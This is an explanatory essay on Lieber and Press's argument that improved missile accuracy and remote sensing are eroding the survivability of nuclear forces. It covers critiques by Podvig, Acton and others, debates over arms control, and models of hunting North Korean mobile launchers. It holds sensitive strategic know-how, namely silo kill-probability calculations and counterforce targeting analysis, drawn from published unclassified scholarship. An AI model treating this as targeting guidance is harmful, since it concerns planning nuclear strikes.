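# Lieber and Press's "The New Era of Counterforce": accuracy, sensing and the survival of nuclear forces

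## Why nuclear deterrence depends on survival, and what Lieber and Press claimed

*The New Era of Counterforce* is a 2017 article in the journal *International Security* by the political scientists Keir Lieber of Georgetown University and Daryl Press of Dartmouth College. They argue that it is becoming much harder for nuclear arsenals to survive a surprise attack, because missiles have become far more accurate and satellites, drones and other sensors far better at finding hidden forces. They had made a narrower version of the argument, mostly about the United States and Russia, in 2006, and in 2020 they published a book that expanded it into a general explanation of great-power rivalry. Critics have contested the evidence, the history and the theory, though several accept that the technology has moved in the direction Lieber and Press describe.

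Nuclear deterrence depends on a threat to retaliate. A government will not attack if it expects to lose more than it gains, and nuclear weapons let even a weak country do enormous harm to a strong one. The threat only works if enough weapons would survive a first strike to hit back, which is called survivability, or second-strike security. A country also needs the will to retaliate, which is hard to demonstrate when it is protecting an ally rather than itself. Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, treats will as a second question, which depends on whether the force would survive at all.

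Counterforce means attacking an opponent's nuclear weapons and their command system rather than its cities. A disarming strike, its most ambitious form, is a first strike meant to destroy so much of the opponent's force that it cannot retaliate effectively. Damage limitation is a lesser aim, in which the attacker destroys or intercepts some of the weapons so that a nuclear war does less harm. Press gives three physical reasons why disarming strikes are difficult. Nuclear weapons are small, so they are easy to hide. Each one is so destructive that the attacker has to find nearly all of them. And missiles mostly get through defences. An attacker who destroyed 95 weapons out of 100, a very good result in ordinary war, might still lose five cities.

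Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Introduction*, define strategic stability as a condition in which rivals deter each other and have no rational incentive to escalate to nuclear use during a conflict. The term usually also means that neither side has a strong incentive to build up its arms.

### Three ways to protect a force, and what each costs

Military planners protect nuclear weapons by hardening, concealment and redundancy. Hardening puts missiles in reinforced silos, aircraft in strengthened shelters and command posts deep underground. But the construction is visible, particularly for a large project like a silo, and because a silo cannot move, an opponent only has to find it once.

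Ballistic missile submarines and mobile launchers (the vehicles that carry, raise and fire land-based missiles) survive by hiding as they move over large areas of sea or land. Aircraft can do something similar by scattering to other airfields or staying airborne during an alert. These weapons have little protection once they are found. Worse, they can "fail deadly", as Lieber and Press put it. If an opponent works out how to locate a hidden force, that force can go from very safe to completely exposed almost overnight, and its owner may not know. A country can learn from published missile accuracies that its silos have become vulnerable, but it sees no such evidence when an opponent successfully tracks its submarines. Press says that this happened in the Cold War, when the United States at times trailed every deployed Soviet missile submarine and Moscow often did not know how exposed its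 submarines were.

Some states combine the two methods. According to the 2017 article, China appeared to plan on moving its mobile missiles in a crisis from peacetime garrisons to remote protected sites. This plan has some of the benefits of both methods, but it also has the weaknesses of both. An attacker could have identified the sites beforehand, or could attack the launchers on the road.

Redundancy means having many weapons, of several types, at many bases, with spare communication links and warning systems. It guards against a design flaw in one warhead as well as against attack. It costs money and alarms rivals, because a government that adds weapons for safety appears to be preparing to use them.

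### The claim and its limits

Lieber and Press make a claim of different strength for each method of protecting nuclear forces. They argue that accuracy has already "largely negated" hardening. Their short version of the article, the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), gives the example of an American submarine-launched warhead, which had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has a very good chance now. Remote sensing, they argue, is still eroding concealment. Redundancy has weakened because of political decisions to make big cuts in arsenals since the Cold War, which left attackers with fewer targets. They attribute the gains in accuracy and sensing to the computer revolution, and list artificial intelligence as one of its products.

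Lieber and Press qualify their claim in ways that later arguments about it often omit. They say some arsenals are becoming more vulnerable than others. Countries with considerable resources can keep their forces safe at a cost, while poorer ones facing rich, technically advanced enemies will struggle. In a 2018 exchange of letters with the physicist Alvin Saperstein and others, Lieber and Press agreed that countermeasures can foil efforts to find and hit nuclear targets, and gave this as the reason rich countries will manage better than poor ones.

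The calculations use unclassified models and show only a trend. The Belfer Center brief grants that the result of a particular strike would depend on many technical and strategic factors. Press wrote in 2023 that nobody outside a few Pentagon offices can measure the balance at a given moment, and that even the Russians and Chinese probably do not know exactly how safe their forces are. He thinks outsiders can judge the direction of change, and that a careful government can still build a robust deterrent with diverse delivery systems, some mobile and some hardened, and without a posture of launching on warning of attack.

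Lieber and Press expect fear of retaliation to keep deterring most disarming strikes, and they don't predict that anyone will attack out of the blue. They say the temptation to strike becomes powerful in extreme cases, especially when an opponent threatens to use nuclear weapons, or starts using them, during a conventional war.

### From American primacy to a general argument

The 2006 articles made bolder and more specific claims. Lieber and Press (2006), in *The Rise of U.S. Nuclear Primacy*, described a stalemate that had held since the early 1960s, when the two superpower arsenals grew too large and sophisticated for either side to destroy the other's. The longer companion piece, *The End of MAD?* (2006), used a simple model of a nuclear exchange to conclude that the United States stood "on the verge of attaining nuclear primacy", meaning it could conceivably destroy Russia's or China's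 long-range weapons in a first strike. (MAD is mutual assured destruction, in which each side can destroy the other even after being hit.) It reached this conclusion because American forces had improved, Russian forces had decayed, and China was modernising very slowly. A summary from Lieber and Press's side, Notre Dame News' *Study offers sobering analysis of US nuclear dominance*, added that an American attack was unlikely.

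Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, challenged the argument about Russian decay. He first noted, in *Speaking of nuclear primacy* (2006), that the claim of primacy required the United States to destroy every Russian strategic launcher. He then examined the evidence item by item in a published letter, *Open to question* (2006).

- Lieber and Press had counted 39 percent fewer long-range bombers, 58 percent fewer land-based intercontinental missiles and 80 percent fewer missile submarines than in the last Soviet days. Podvig accepted the figures as generally correct. But on the same kind of count the United States had 66 percent fewer bombers, 50 percent fewer missiles and less than half its Cold War submarines.
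- They had written that Russian bombers rarely trained. He counted four major exercises in 2005 alone.
- They had said that failed tests were holding up the new Topol-M missile. Of 15 flight tests, one had failed. Old silo missiles, too, kept passing their tests after 25 years or more.
- Russia might indeed fall to about 150 land-based missiles, but roughly half of those would be mobile. Nobody outside knew much about how often they left their garrisons, and a low patrol rate is not a rate of zero.
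- The authors had a scenario in which Russian leaders learned of the attack only when the warheads went off. Podvig called it impossible, because missiles fired from the Pacific, through the gap in Russian radar, could not reach all the targets that a first strike had to hit.

The objection about mobile missiles is the most damaging. If a strike must destroy every launcher to succeed, a handful surviving in the forest is enough to make it fail. Safranchuk (2006), writing in the journal *China Security*, reported similar complaints from Russia that Lieber and Press had exaggerated the decay of its arsenal and warning system. In *Nuclear primacy again* (2006), Podvig did credit them with answering two other critics well. One was the strategist Keith Payne. The other was an assistant secretary of defense who denied that Washington was seeking such a capability, though it could exist whether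 or not anyone intended it.

Lieber and Press (2016), in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict*, a reprint of a 2013 essay, later called Russia the hardest case for their claim and said that the Russian-American balance had never been their main message. They withdrew nothing about the model, but they recast "nuclear primacy" as "strategic primacy", meaning that the United States was seeking the ability to defeat enemy nuclear forces with everything it had, including missile defence, anti-submarine warfare, cyber operations and precise conventional weapons. This does not answer Podvig, who disputed the model's inputs. It does make their later argument depend less on whether he was right, because by 2017 that argument rested less on the poor condition of one country's forces than on technologies that many countries can acquire.

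Lieber and Press also explain why a US president might want to strike first. Leaders who lose conventional wars to the United States tend to end up in prison or dead; Lieber and Press cite Manuel Noriega, Saddam Hussein and Muammar Qaddafi. A leader facing such a defeat has a strong reason to use a nuclear weapon to force a halt, much as NATO planned from the mid-1960s on to do if the Soviet Union invaded. The president would then badly want to be able to destroy the rest of that leader's arsenal.

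The last step was Lieber and Press's book, *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020), whose third chapter updates the 2017 article. In the acknowledgments, they credit a day-long workshop in Chicago with convincing them that their manuscript, which they had framed far more narrowly, was a critique of a whole theory of international politics.

### If nuclear weapons make states safe, why do they compete?

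The political scientists Robert Jervis, Kenneth Waltz and Charles Glaser developed that theory, known as the theory of the nuclear revolution, late in the Cold War. Avey (2023), in *Just Like Yesterday?*, gives the fullest recent account of it. According to the theory, once two states both have secure second-strike forces, neither can win a war against the other, and this condition is very hard to undo. Most of the traditional reasons for rivalry then fall away. Extra weapons bring no advantage, and allies and strategic territory matter less because shifting the balance of power would not let either side win. A state can also accept a deal that helps its rival more than itself. Crises should be rare, since the side defending the status quo usually cares more and will not give in.

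The Cold War did not look like this, and the theory's supporters knew it. They blamed misguided leaders, military bureaucracies and domestic politics. Lieber and Press think the leaders understood their situation perfectly well. Survivability depends on technology and on what opponents do, so a stalemate can be reversed. A state that knows this will keep improving its forces. It will watch its rival's economy, because a richer rival can spend more on finding and destroying the state's nuclear weapons. It will want allies for their resources and territory, and it may try to break the stalemate before the other side does.

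This argument has to explain why the superpowers kept competing in years when neither could carry out a disarming strike. Lieber and Press date that period from the mid-1960s, and their book labels all of 1965 to 1990 as a period of mutual assured destruction. Present vulnerability therefore cannot have caused the competition in those years, so the argument has to explain it entirely by the fear (or hope) of future vulnerability.

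ISSF's *Policy Roundtable 1-4* credits Lieber and Press, along with Brendan Green and Austin Long, with showing that the United States never fully accepted mutual vulnerability. Green's book on the Nixon, Ford and Carter years uses declassified documents to show why the superpowers competed under stalemate. Moscow's worries would have been justified, given what the American navy was doing to Soviet submarines.

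Craig and Amadae (2021) make the sharpest reply in *The myth of the nuclear revolution*, a review essay in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*. They accept the technical claims but reject the inference that a state must have good strategic reasons for something it does for decades. Washington refused to recognise communist China for thirty years and fought in Vietnam for a decade, and it defended both policies as strategy. Talking about "the state" also hides the difference between generals who planned to win a nuclear war and presidents who made major concessions over Berlin and Cuba to avoid one, despite a huge nuclear advantage. Their best example is Presidential Directive 59, which Jimmy Carter issued in 1980 to move American policy towards being able to fight a nuclear war. The review follows Green in attributing the change to new American interpretations of Soviet doctrine and civil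 defence rather than to a new Soviet weapon.

Technology can always change, so the possibility of reversal is always present and cannot by itself explain why a government competed hard in one decade and less hard in another. One could answer that a new reading of Soviet intentions makes people fear for the future, but then the explanation starts to fit anything.

Comparing countries supports the same conclusion. Avey observes that Britain and France behaved much more as the theory of the nuclear revolution expects, while the United States, with the safest homeland, pursued the most expansive nuclear policy. If fear of losing a secure deterrent were the main cause of competition, the weaker nuclear states should have competed hardest. The 2016 essay itself ties the American search for primacy to a broad definition of national interests and a worldwide set of alliances. Fear of reversal seems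 a good explanation of why states keep modernising and diversifying their deterrents, but a much weaker one of why the United States kept seeking superiority. That looks more like a choice that its wealth and commitments made attractive.

Defenders of the older theory explain the rivalry differently. Retelling Jervis, d'Ambruoso (2021) argues in *Long Live the (Nuclear) Revolution* that when officials can fight nuclear wars only in their heads, beliefs and symbols take over much of the role that battlefield results used to play. States can compete in this way without any real prospect of disarming each other. Avey partly defends the theory. Its critics all concede that major war between nuclear states has become unlikely, and he thinks a delicate balance may even help keep it unlikely, because leaders back off when they put vulnerable forces on alert in a crisis and see how easily they could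 lose control of events.

### How likely does retaliation have to be?

How much the vulnerability of nuclear forces matters depends on what it takes to deter an attack, which scholars have long disputed. Optimists, among them Waltz and McGeorge Bundy, hold that a small chance of nuclear retaliation is enough. Avery Goldstein argues that a state need not convince an attacker that retaliation is certain, or even likely, "only that it is possible". Pessimists reply that retaliation must be assured, because deterrence has to hold against the most aggressive enemy on the worst day of a war. Optimists also think the threat of losing a couple of cities is enough to deter, while pessimists think the threatened damage must be far greater.

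If a country has 20 launchers and an attacker has an independent 90 percent chance of destroying each one, two survive on average, and the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. If the attacker's chance rises to 99 percent per launcher, the chance that at least one survives falls to about 18 percent. A pessimist would conclude that the deterrent has collapsed, while an optimist would doubt that any president would accept roughly one chance in five of losing a city. But assuming independence overstates the survival chances of forces that hide, because a breakthrough that exposes one submarine may expose them all, while their owner still believes the 88 percent estimate.

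Governments have mostly sided with the pessimists about their own forces. Press says China was the one long-standing exception, since it called its small and vulnerable arsenal sufficient, but that it has since begun to build an assured deterrent. Supporters of the optimistic view can point to the outcome of crises. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, accepts the trends in the 2017 article but suspects that it somewhat exaggerates the exposure of submarines and mobile launchers. He adds that it has always been doubtful whether small arsenals could survive an attack. Stronger enemies considered destroying them, but none of those crises ended in a disarming strike. Conventional deterrence, alliances, norms and geography all helped restrain those enemies.

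That record should lower estimates of how readily vulnerability leads to attack. But it comes from crises, and Lieber and Press worry mainly about wars. In the book they call the small Soviet arsenal of the 1950s "a double-edged sword" because it made American aggression less likely in peacetime but would have drawn a massive strike once fighting began, as the United States planned. No such war has tested either view. Ludvik also found that would-be attackers strongly preferred to use conventional weapons for such attacks. Those weapons are improving, so past restraint may have come partly from a lack of suitable conventional weapons.

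Keith Shimko restates the optimistic position in *Roundtable Review 16-33* (Shimko, Avey and colleagues, 2025), a discussion of James Lebovic's book against nuclear superiority. He writes that the mere possibility of a devastating response is what makes leaders cautious and that superiority changes little, with the same exception for a disarming first-strike capability. In their 2017 article, Lieber and Press try to avoid this dispute by saying that, whatever level of risk a government wants to pose to an attacker, better counterforce means it must do more to keep posing it. This is true, but it doesn't establish how much the effect matters. For Goldstein, a fall in the chance of retaliation from 95 to 50 percent would change very little, while for a planner who insists on assured retaliation it would be a disaster.

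## Missile accuracy, hardened targets and the case against arms cuts

A nuclear warhead destroys a missile silo if it explodes close enough. How close depends on the power of the explosion and the strength of the silo, which engineers express as the blast pressure it can withstand, in pounds per square inch (psi). Analysts call this distance the lethal radius. They measure a missile's accuracy by its circular error probable (CEP), the median miss distance: half the warheads land within it. The standard formula for one warhead combines these with the missile's reliability:

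chance of destruction = reliability × (1 − 0.5^((lethal radius ÷ CEP)²))

Half of the warheads that work will destroy the target if the lethal radius equals the CEP, and 94 percent will if it is twice the CEP. Reliability here excludes anything the enemy does to stop the warhead, as in the American military's definition quoted in the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*.

Lieber and Press apply the formula to a silo that can withstand 3,000 psi, assuming 80 percent reliability. The best American land-based missile of 1985, the Minuteman III, had a CEP of 183 metres, and they give it a 54 percent chance of destroying the silo. Dividing by 0.8 shows that 67.5 percent of working warheads landed close enough to destroy it, which implies a lethal radius of about 233 metres. Better guidance later cut the missile's CEP to 120 metres. The ratio of 233 to 120, squared, is 3.77,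 and 0.5 to the power of 3.77 is 0.073, so about 93 percent of working warheads now land close enough. Multiplying by 0.8 gives a 74 percent chance of destroying the silo.

A formula in Snyder (2024), *Assessing the Lethality of Conventional Weapons against Strategic Missile Silos*, gives similar results. It calculates the blast pressure at any distance from a nuclear explosion on the ground, and it puts the lethal radius of the Minuteman's 335-kiloton warhead at about 223 metres, which would lower the two results to 51 and 73 percent. Snyder also explains that no silo has one exact breaking point, because the pressure from a bigger warhead lasts longer. A silo might survive a given pressure from a 500-kiloton explosion but be destroyed by the same pressure from one twice as large. Soil and groundwater also matter. Scholars who allowed for such effects found either slightly more surviving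 silos or about the same number.

Submarine missiles improved far more. Their chance of destroying a hardened target rose from 9 percent in 1985 to 80 percent for a Trident II carrying the W88, the larger of its two warhead types. On the same formula, the 1985 figure implies a CEP about 2.4 times the lethal radius. The 80 percent figure equals the assumed reliability, so practically every warhead that works now lands close enough to destroy its target.

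In the Belfer Center brief, Lieber and Press instead put a modern missile's chance of success at about 90 percent. They do not state the reliability there, but greater accuracy cannot explain the difference, because a missile that works 80 percent of the time cannot succeed more often than that. They must have assumed reliability of about 90 percent, and they write in the article that there is much evidence that modern missiles exceed that level.

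An attacker would normally aim at least two warheads at each silo. The table shows how many of 200 silos would survive on average. Lieber and Press give the figure of 42; the others follow from the formula.

| Attacking missile | Warheads per silo | Chance per warhead | Average survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III, 1985 | 2 | 54% | 42 |
| Minuteman III, newer guidance | 2 | 74% | about 13 |
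| Trident II with W88, 80% reliable | 2 | 80% | 8 |
| Trident II with W88, 90% reliable | 2 | 90% | 2 |
| Trident II with W88, 90% reliable | 3 | 90% | 0.2 |

### Fratricide, fuses and retargeting

For most of the nuclear age, aiming a third warhead at a silo added little because of fratricide, in which one warhead's explosion destroys or deflects another that arrives later. Warheads aimed at the same silo have to arrive at least three to five seconds apart, or the heat, blast and radiation of the first will ruin the second. But an explosion low enough to destroy a silo also vaporises soil, which solidifies after six to eight seconds into a cloud of dust that takes about 20 minutes to settle. Warheads travel so fast that even small particles can destroy them. An attacker therefore had time for only two warheads, and if the first one missed, its dust protected the silo from the third and fourth.

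Dust only helps the defender if the silo beneath it is still intact, so it is a problem for the attacker only when a warhead misses. A warhead that hits destroys the silo, and one that fails usually never explodes near the target. By the figures above, 26 percent of Minuteman warheads would have missed in 1985 and about 6 percent would miss with the newer guidance, while a Trident with the W88 would almost never miss. Lieber and Press conclude that the "miss" category "has virtually disappeared", which fits the Trident better than the Minuteman.

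Lieber and Press's hypothetical attack on 200 silos would require 400 W88 warheads at two per silo, or 600 at three. By the count they cite, the United States had 384 in 2016. It had twice as many of the smaller W76, which was much less effective against silos until the navy fitted it with a new fuse.

This compensating fuse uses an altimeter to work out whether the warhead will fall short of the target or overshoot it. If the warhead will fall short, the fuse delays the explosion so that the warhead travels further and explodes lower. If it will overshoot, the fuse sets it off earlier and higher. This corrects errors along the flight path but not to either side. Lieber and Press, drawing on work by the physicist Theodore Postol, estimate that the fuse closes about half the gap between the two warheads. In their model, firing two W76s at each of 200 silos leaves one silo surviving. The fuse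 roughly triples the number of submarine warheads that can threaten silos, so it probably matters more to the argument than the third warhead.

If a missile breaks down during launch, its crew can detect the failure and assign its target to a missile in reserve, a technique called retargeting. American land-based launch centres gained the equipment for this in the 1990s and submarines in the early 2000s. Lieber and Press find that, with retargeting and 90 percent reliability, two W88s per silo should destroy all 200 silos. The replacement would have to arrive in a second gap between explosions, perhaps on a higher trajectory to clear the dust. Lieber and Press do not know whether American war plans use retargeting.

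Submarines also let an attacker fire from close range and from unexpected directions, which shortens the warning time. Their missiles can reach silos that mountains shield from missiles coming over the pole.

### What the calculation leaves out

These calculations assume that the missiles are still in their silos when the attack arrives. If a government launches its missiles when it detects an attack, the incoming warheads will hit empty silos. Lieber and Press say they did not model this possibility, the skill of the attacking forces or the quality of their intelligence. Leitenberg (1985), in *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*, had argued that it matters "overwhelmingly" which side fires first and whether the other side waits. He thought that most published estimates ignored such uncertainties and so greatly exaggerated the damage a Soviet strike would do to American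 silos, and that estimates of an American strike were just as doubtful.

The formula also assumes that missiles fail independently. But missiles of one type share a design, parts and maintenance, and nobody has ever launched hundreds of them at once. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that a common fault disables the whole type. This adds an average of four surviving silos to the 0.2 in the last row of the table, but the greater danger for the attacker is the 2 percent chance that all 200 survive. A systematic aiming error would have a similar effect, because the second and third warheads would miss in the same direction as the first. Mixing missile types reduces this risk but does not remove it.

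Poor intelligence could spoil even an attack on silos, because an attacker who knows where every silo is may not know which ones hold missiles.

These omissions do not reverse the trend towards vulnerable silos. *ICBM vulnerability*, an older review in the *American Journal of Physics*, had already forecast that American silos would certainly be vulnerable by the mid-1990s. The omissions matter more for the stronger conclusion that a president could count on destroying every silo, because a leader deciding whether to attack would care most about the chance of something going wrong that nobody had modelled.

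### Could a nuclear strike kill few civilians?

Lieber and Press also claim that accuracy has made a nuclear disarming strike with few civilian deaths possible for the first time. Fallout forms when an explosion near the ground draws soil into the fireball and makes it radioactive. Above a certain height, the fallout threshold, very little soil gets in, but a large warhead cannot produce enough pressure to destroy a silo from that height. According to Lieber and Press, the largest weapon that can destroy a 3,000 psi target from above the threshold has a yield of 0.35 kilotons, about a thousandth of the Minuteman warhead's. Against a 1,000 psi shelter for mobile missiles, the limit is about 50 kilotons.

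Weapons this small have to land very close to their targets. The lethal radius grows only with the cube root of the yield, so halving the CEP lets a warhead with an eighth of the yield be equally effective. Press calculates that American missiles could now use about 1/64 of the yield they needed in 1985. His own accuracy figures, 183 metres then and the equivalent of about 60 metres now, give about 1/28, which is still a large reduction.

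To show the effect on civilians, Lieber and Press used unclassified Defense Department software to simulate two attacks on five hardened sites in North Korea. The real locations are secret, so they invented sites around the edge of the country. In the first attack, ten W88 warheads of 455 kilotons exploded on the ground, two at each site. In the second, twenty B61 bombs of 0.3 kilotons exploded in the air, four at each site. Both attacks had a better than 95 percent chance of destroying each target. In the simulation, the large warheads killed millions of people across the Korean peninsula. The small bombs killed about as many as conventional operations would, provided the sites were outside cities.

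Lieber and Press caution against trusting the precise results, because the wind changes constantly, but they argue that the second attack produced so little fallout that the wind hardly mattered. They also note that a government could deny an attacker this option by moving its weapons into cities, though the weapons might then be easier to watch.

Lieber and Press estimate that a 0.3-kiloton weapon needs a CEP of 10 to 15 metres to be effective against a hardened target, and they thought the new B61-12 guided bomb could probably achieve it. In 2023 Press put the B61-12's accuracy at "perhaps 30 meters" without satellite navigation, which may not work in a nuclear war. By Snyder's blast formula, one 0.3-kiloton bomb with that accuracy has roughly a 30 percent chance of destroying a 3,000 psi target, and four have about a 76 percent chance, assuming none malfunctions. A softer shelter would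 be easier to destroy. Aircraft would also have to carry the bombs to their targets.

So the claim applies best to a small country with weak air defences and few targets. China is very different. In *Radioactive Fallout and Potential Fatalities from Nuclear Attacks* (2023), Philippe and Stepanov examined strikes using one or two warheads per silo on its new silo fields, and found that the wind could carry lethal doses of radiation. In *Two Myths about Counterforce* (War on the Rocks, 2023), James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, cites an estimate of millions of deaths if people took shelter and tens of millions if they did not. Most would be in Beijing, which is 700 kilometres from the nearest field but usually downwind. Lieber and Press later wrote, in a 2023 brief on American nuclear strategy, that many Russian and Chinese military targets would require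 ground bursts with large plumes of fallout.

### Who relies on silos?

Rachel Carr and Thomas MacDonald of MIT accepted the technical argument about accuracy but doubted its importance. In the 2018 exchange that included Saperstein's letter, they wrote that only the United States and Russia kept a significant share of their nuclear weapons in silos. The vulnerability of silos had been known for decades and was one reason for having submarines, mobile launchers and bombers.

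Lieber and Press replied that many countries without silos still depend on hardened shelters, warhead bunkers and command posts. This is a good answer for a surprise attack in peacetime, when most mobile missiles are in their garrisons, but a weaker one for the case that worries Lieber and Press most, a conventional war in which one side fears defeat. By then a prudent government would have moved its launchers out of their shelters, and the attacker would have to find them. Bunkers and command posts would still be exposed because they cannot move.

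China's new silos have made Carr and MacDonald's point about how few countries depend on silos out of date. For decades China had about 20 silos, according to a Federation of American Scientists report summarised in CounterVortex's *China*. Desai (2021) counted about 120 new ones under construction at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 29 near Ordos, or 259 in all. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) report in *Chinese nuclear weapons 2025* that China was still working on the three fields in 2025 and was also building more silos for older missiles.

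Building more silos can make up for some of the protection each one lost when accuracy "largely negated" hardening. Aiming two warheads at each of China's 259 new silos would take 518, nearly a third of the roughly 1,660 strategic weapons that the United States has deployed, according to the National Institute for Public Policy (2025), a Virginia research group that favours a larger American arsenal. Many of those warheads might also be wasted. When the silo fields came to light, the missile specialist Jeffrey Lewis suggested that China might be planning a "shell game", with a few missiles spread among many silos, as The War Zone's *China Increasing Its Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Silos By A Factor Of Ten* recounts. An attacker who could not tell full silos from empty ones would have to hit them all. If Lewis is right, China has responded to the loss of hardening with both redundancy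 and concealment.

### The case against arms cuts

During the Cold War, supporters of arms control generally assumed that smaller arsenals were safer. Press agrees that equal cuts made sense then. Only nuclear weapons could destroy hardened sites, so each cut removed some of the attacker's weapons along with some of the targets. Conventional weapons upset this balance because nuclear treaties do not limit them.

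Suppose two rivals each have 500 silos holding one warhead apiece, and destroying a silo takes two warheads. If one side fires all its warheads, it destroys about 250 silos, half the other's force. If both sides first cut to 100 silos, it destroys about 50, which is still half. Now suppose the attacker also has 300 conventional missiles, each with a 90 percent chance of destroying a silo. Used alone against 500 silos, these missiles would leave at least 230 on average. Against 100 silos, the attacker could fire three at each, leaving an average of 0.1.

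In 2017 Lieber and Press's claims about conventional weapons were partly a forecast, and Carr and MacDonald complained that they were unsupported. Snyder has since supplied much of the missing analysis. He modelled two American cruise missiles, the Tomahawk and the air-launched JASSM, that burrow into the ground before exploding and damage a silo by shaking the earth around it. He found their chance of destroying a silo "typically well above 90%", about the same as for American nuclear missiles. That figure does not account for reliability or air defences. The missiles are also slower than sound, so a government that spotted hundreds of them heading inland would have longer to decide whether to launch its own. Snyder's findings strengthen Ludvik's 2017 suggestion that conventional weapons might prove the greater long-term danger to nuclear forces.

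One possible response is to limit the conventional missiles too. According to Snyder, Russia has insisted on this since 2011 for any future nuclear treaty. Lieber and Press doubt that such limits are practical, because accuracy and sensing are now central to conventional warfare and no major power will give them up. In the Belfer Center brief, they accept that arms cuts can save money and improve relations between rivals. Their argument is most persuasive for a country with a small arsenal and a much richer enemy, and gives less reason to fear modest cuts by a country with hundreds of weapons on several kinds of launcher.

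### Does aiming at weapons drive up arsenals?

Acton argues in War on the Rocks that enough Russian and Chinese weapons would survive any American first strike to make it useless for limiting damage. He concludes that planning for such strikes adds nothing to deterrence and is dangerous, because it gives Moscow and Beijing a reason to use nuclear weapons early in a conventional war, before they lose them. He also expects that if the United States builds more warheads to cover more targets, its rivals will add more targets. He would have the United States target conventional forces and war industry instead.

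He also rejects the idea that counterforce spares cities. The headquarters of China's rocket force is in Beijing, and a Russian mobile missile base lies within 30 kilometres of central Novosibirsk. He acknowledges that his own target list would include cities in a large war.

Lieber and Press disagree with Acton less than their 2017 article would suggest. In the Atlantic Council's *US Strategy and Force Posture for an Era of Nuclear Tripolarity* (2023), they warn that a policy of aiming only at military targets will push the United States into an arms race with both Russia and China. If retaliation means hitting enemy cities with 100 warheads, they reckon an arsenal of 1,000 might be enough to ensure that 100 survive an attack. Hitting 300 hardened silos twice takes 600 surviving warheads, which would require an arsenal of 6,000 at the same survival rate.

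A third nuclear power makes arms cuts riskier, because after absorbing a Russian attack and retaliating, the United States would still need enough weapons to deter China. Planners call this the "third man in" problem. Lieber and Press propose that the United States keep and gradually improve its counterforce weapons for use against small arsenals such as North Korea's. It would deter an all-out Russian or Chinese attack on the American homeland by openly threatening the attacker's cities. That would reverse a policy against deliberately targeting civilians and raise serious legal problems, which they acknowledge.

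The brief is hard to reconcile with the end of the 2017 article, where Lieber and Press said that arms racing seemed inevitable and doubted that restraint would bring much benefit. By 2023 they thought the United States could avoid at least part of the race by setting less demanding goals for its nuclear weapons. The two positions are consistent if a government needs enough weapons for some to survive an attack but does not need one for every enemy silo.

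Supporters of counterforce reply, in the National Institute for Public Policy's *Proceedings November 2023* (2024), that Russia and China were expanding their arsenals well before the current American modernisation, so American targeting cannot be the cause. The timing does not rule that out, because American missiles had been growing more accurate since the 1980s and Beijing could have been reacting to that. The institute also argues that a minimal deterrent aimed at cities would require hugely expensive conventional forces, but Lieber and Press had explicitly rejected one.

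New START, the treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired in February 2026. The immediate American choice is now whether to add warheads rather than cut them. In their 2023 brief, Lieber and Press estimated that the United States could load 400 more warheads onto its Minuteman missiles and between 500 and 1,000 onto the submarines usually at sea. The National Institute for Public Policy recommends adding warheads this way and says the United States could load the submarine missiles within months. More warheads on the same Minuteman missiles would not make those missiles harder to destroy, as Lieber and Press point out, but would give Russia and China more to fear from an American first strike.

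## Remote sensing, mobile missiles and submarines

An accurate missile is useless against a launcher or submarine that the attacker cannot find. Lieber and Press call getting intelligence about targets, especially mobile ones, the biggest remaining obstacle to counterforce, but they argue that five trends in remote sensing are reducing that obstacle.

- Platforms: drones, seabed devices and hidden ground sensors have joined the satellites, submarines and spy planes of the Cold War, and intelligence agencies can also break into computers.
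- Signals: sensors now work across the whole electromagnetic spectrum. Analysts can identify vapours leaking from a distant plant or detect structures underground.
- Persistence: early satellites and spy planes took snapshots. A drone can loiter near a target, and a ground sensor can watch a road junction for months.
- Resolution: the first American spy satellite could make out objects 25 feet across. Commercial satellites now manage one foot, and American spy satellites reportedly less than four inches.
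- Transmission speed: early satellites dropped canisters of film, and pictures could take weeks to reach an analyst. They now arrive almost at once.

### The North Korean model

Lieber and Press modelled an American-led hunt for North Korea's mobile missiles to estimate the combined effect of these trends. They assumed that the launchers stay in hardened shelters in peacetime and that some disperse in a war. The hunters must first learn where the garrisons, patrol routes and command links are. Once the war starts, they have to detect vehicles that might be launchers, usually with sensors that cover a wide area in little detail, and then identify them with a closer look.

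The satellites in the model carry synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which forms detailed images at night and through cloud. SAR could not image moving targets until engineers found ways to process the data. Lieber and Press assume that a satellite can now pick out a moving truck anywhere in a strip 150 kilometres wide. A launcher drives at about 40 kilometres an hour, so it would take around two hours to reach the edge from a garrison in the middle of the strip. The evidence for that width came from a civilian satellite tracking ships at sea, though one of the scientists involved told them the method should work for trucks.

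With a digital map of North Korea's roads and terrain, they calculated what share of the roads each type of sensor could see.

| Sensors | Share of roads | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| One radar satellite | 90% | Average view during a usable pass |
| Four standoff drones | 54% | Continuous view from 80 km outside the border |
| Four penetrating drones | 84% | Roads they can observe within five minutes of an alert |
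| Both groups of drones | 97% | Roads covered in either way |

Each satellite makes about 2.5 usable passes a day. Lieber and Press say that if the United States and its allies shared their satellites, North Korean crews would have as little as 24 minutes between passes. The article's other figures imply a slightly longer gap. It lists 20 military and intelligence satellites, which at 2.5 passes each would make 50 passes a day, or one every 29 minutes. A 24-minute gap requires 60 passes a day, and so either 24 satellites or three passes per satellite. Four civilian satellites would make up the difference, but Lieber and Press say they excluded civilian satellites.

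Sharing between countries matters much more than this discrepancy, because only six of the 20 satellites are American, and those six alone would pass about every 96 minutes. The gaps between passes also vary. If 50 passes a day came at random times, about one gap in eight would last more than an hour. Real orbits are predictable, so a crew with good tracking data could plan its moves for the longer gaps.

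### Why seeing a road is not finding a launcher

The 97 percent figure combines two kinds of coverage. The standoff drones monitor 54 percent of the roads continuously. The penetrating drones, which are stealthy and fly inside North Korea, add another 43 percent, but they investigate only after another sensor has detected something. On those roads, the first alert has to come from a satellite that passes overhead intermittently or from a ground sensor that someone has managed to plant. Keeping four penetrating drones in position would take at least 12 aircraft, not counting any losses to air defences.

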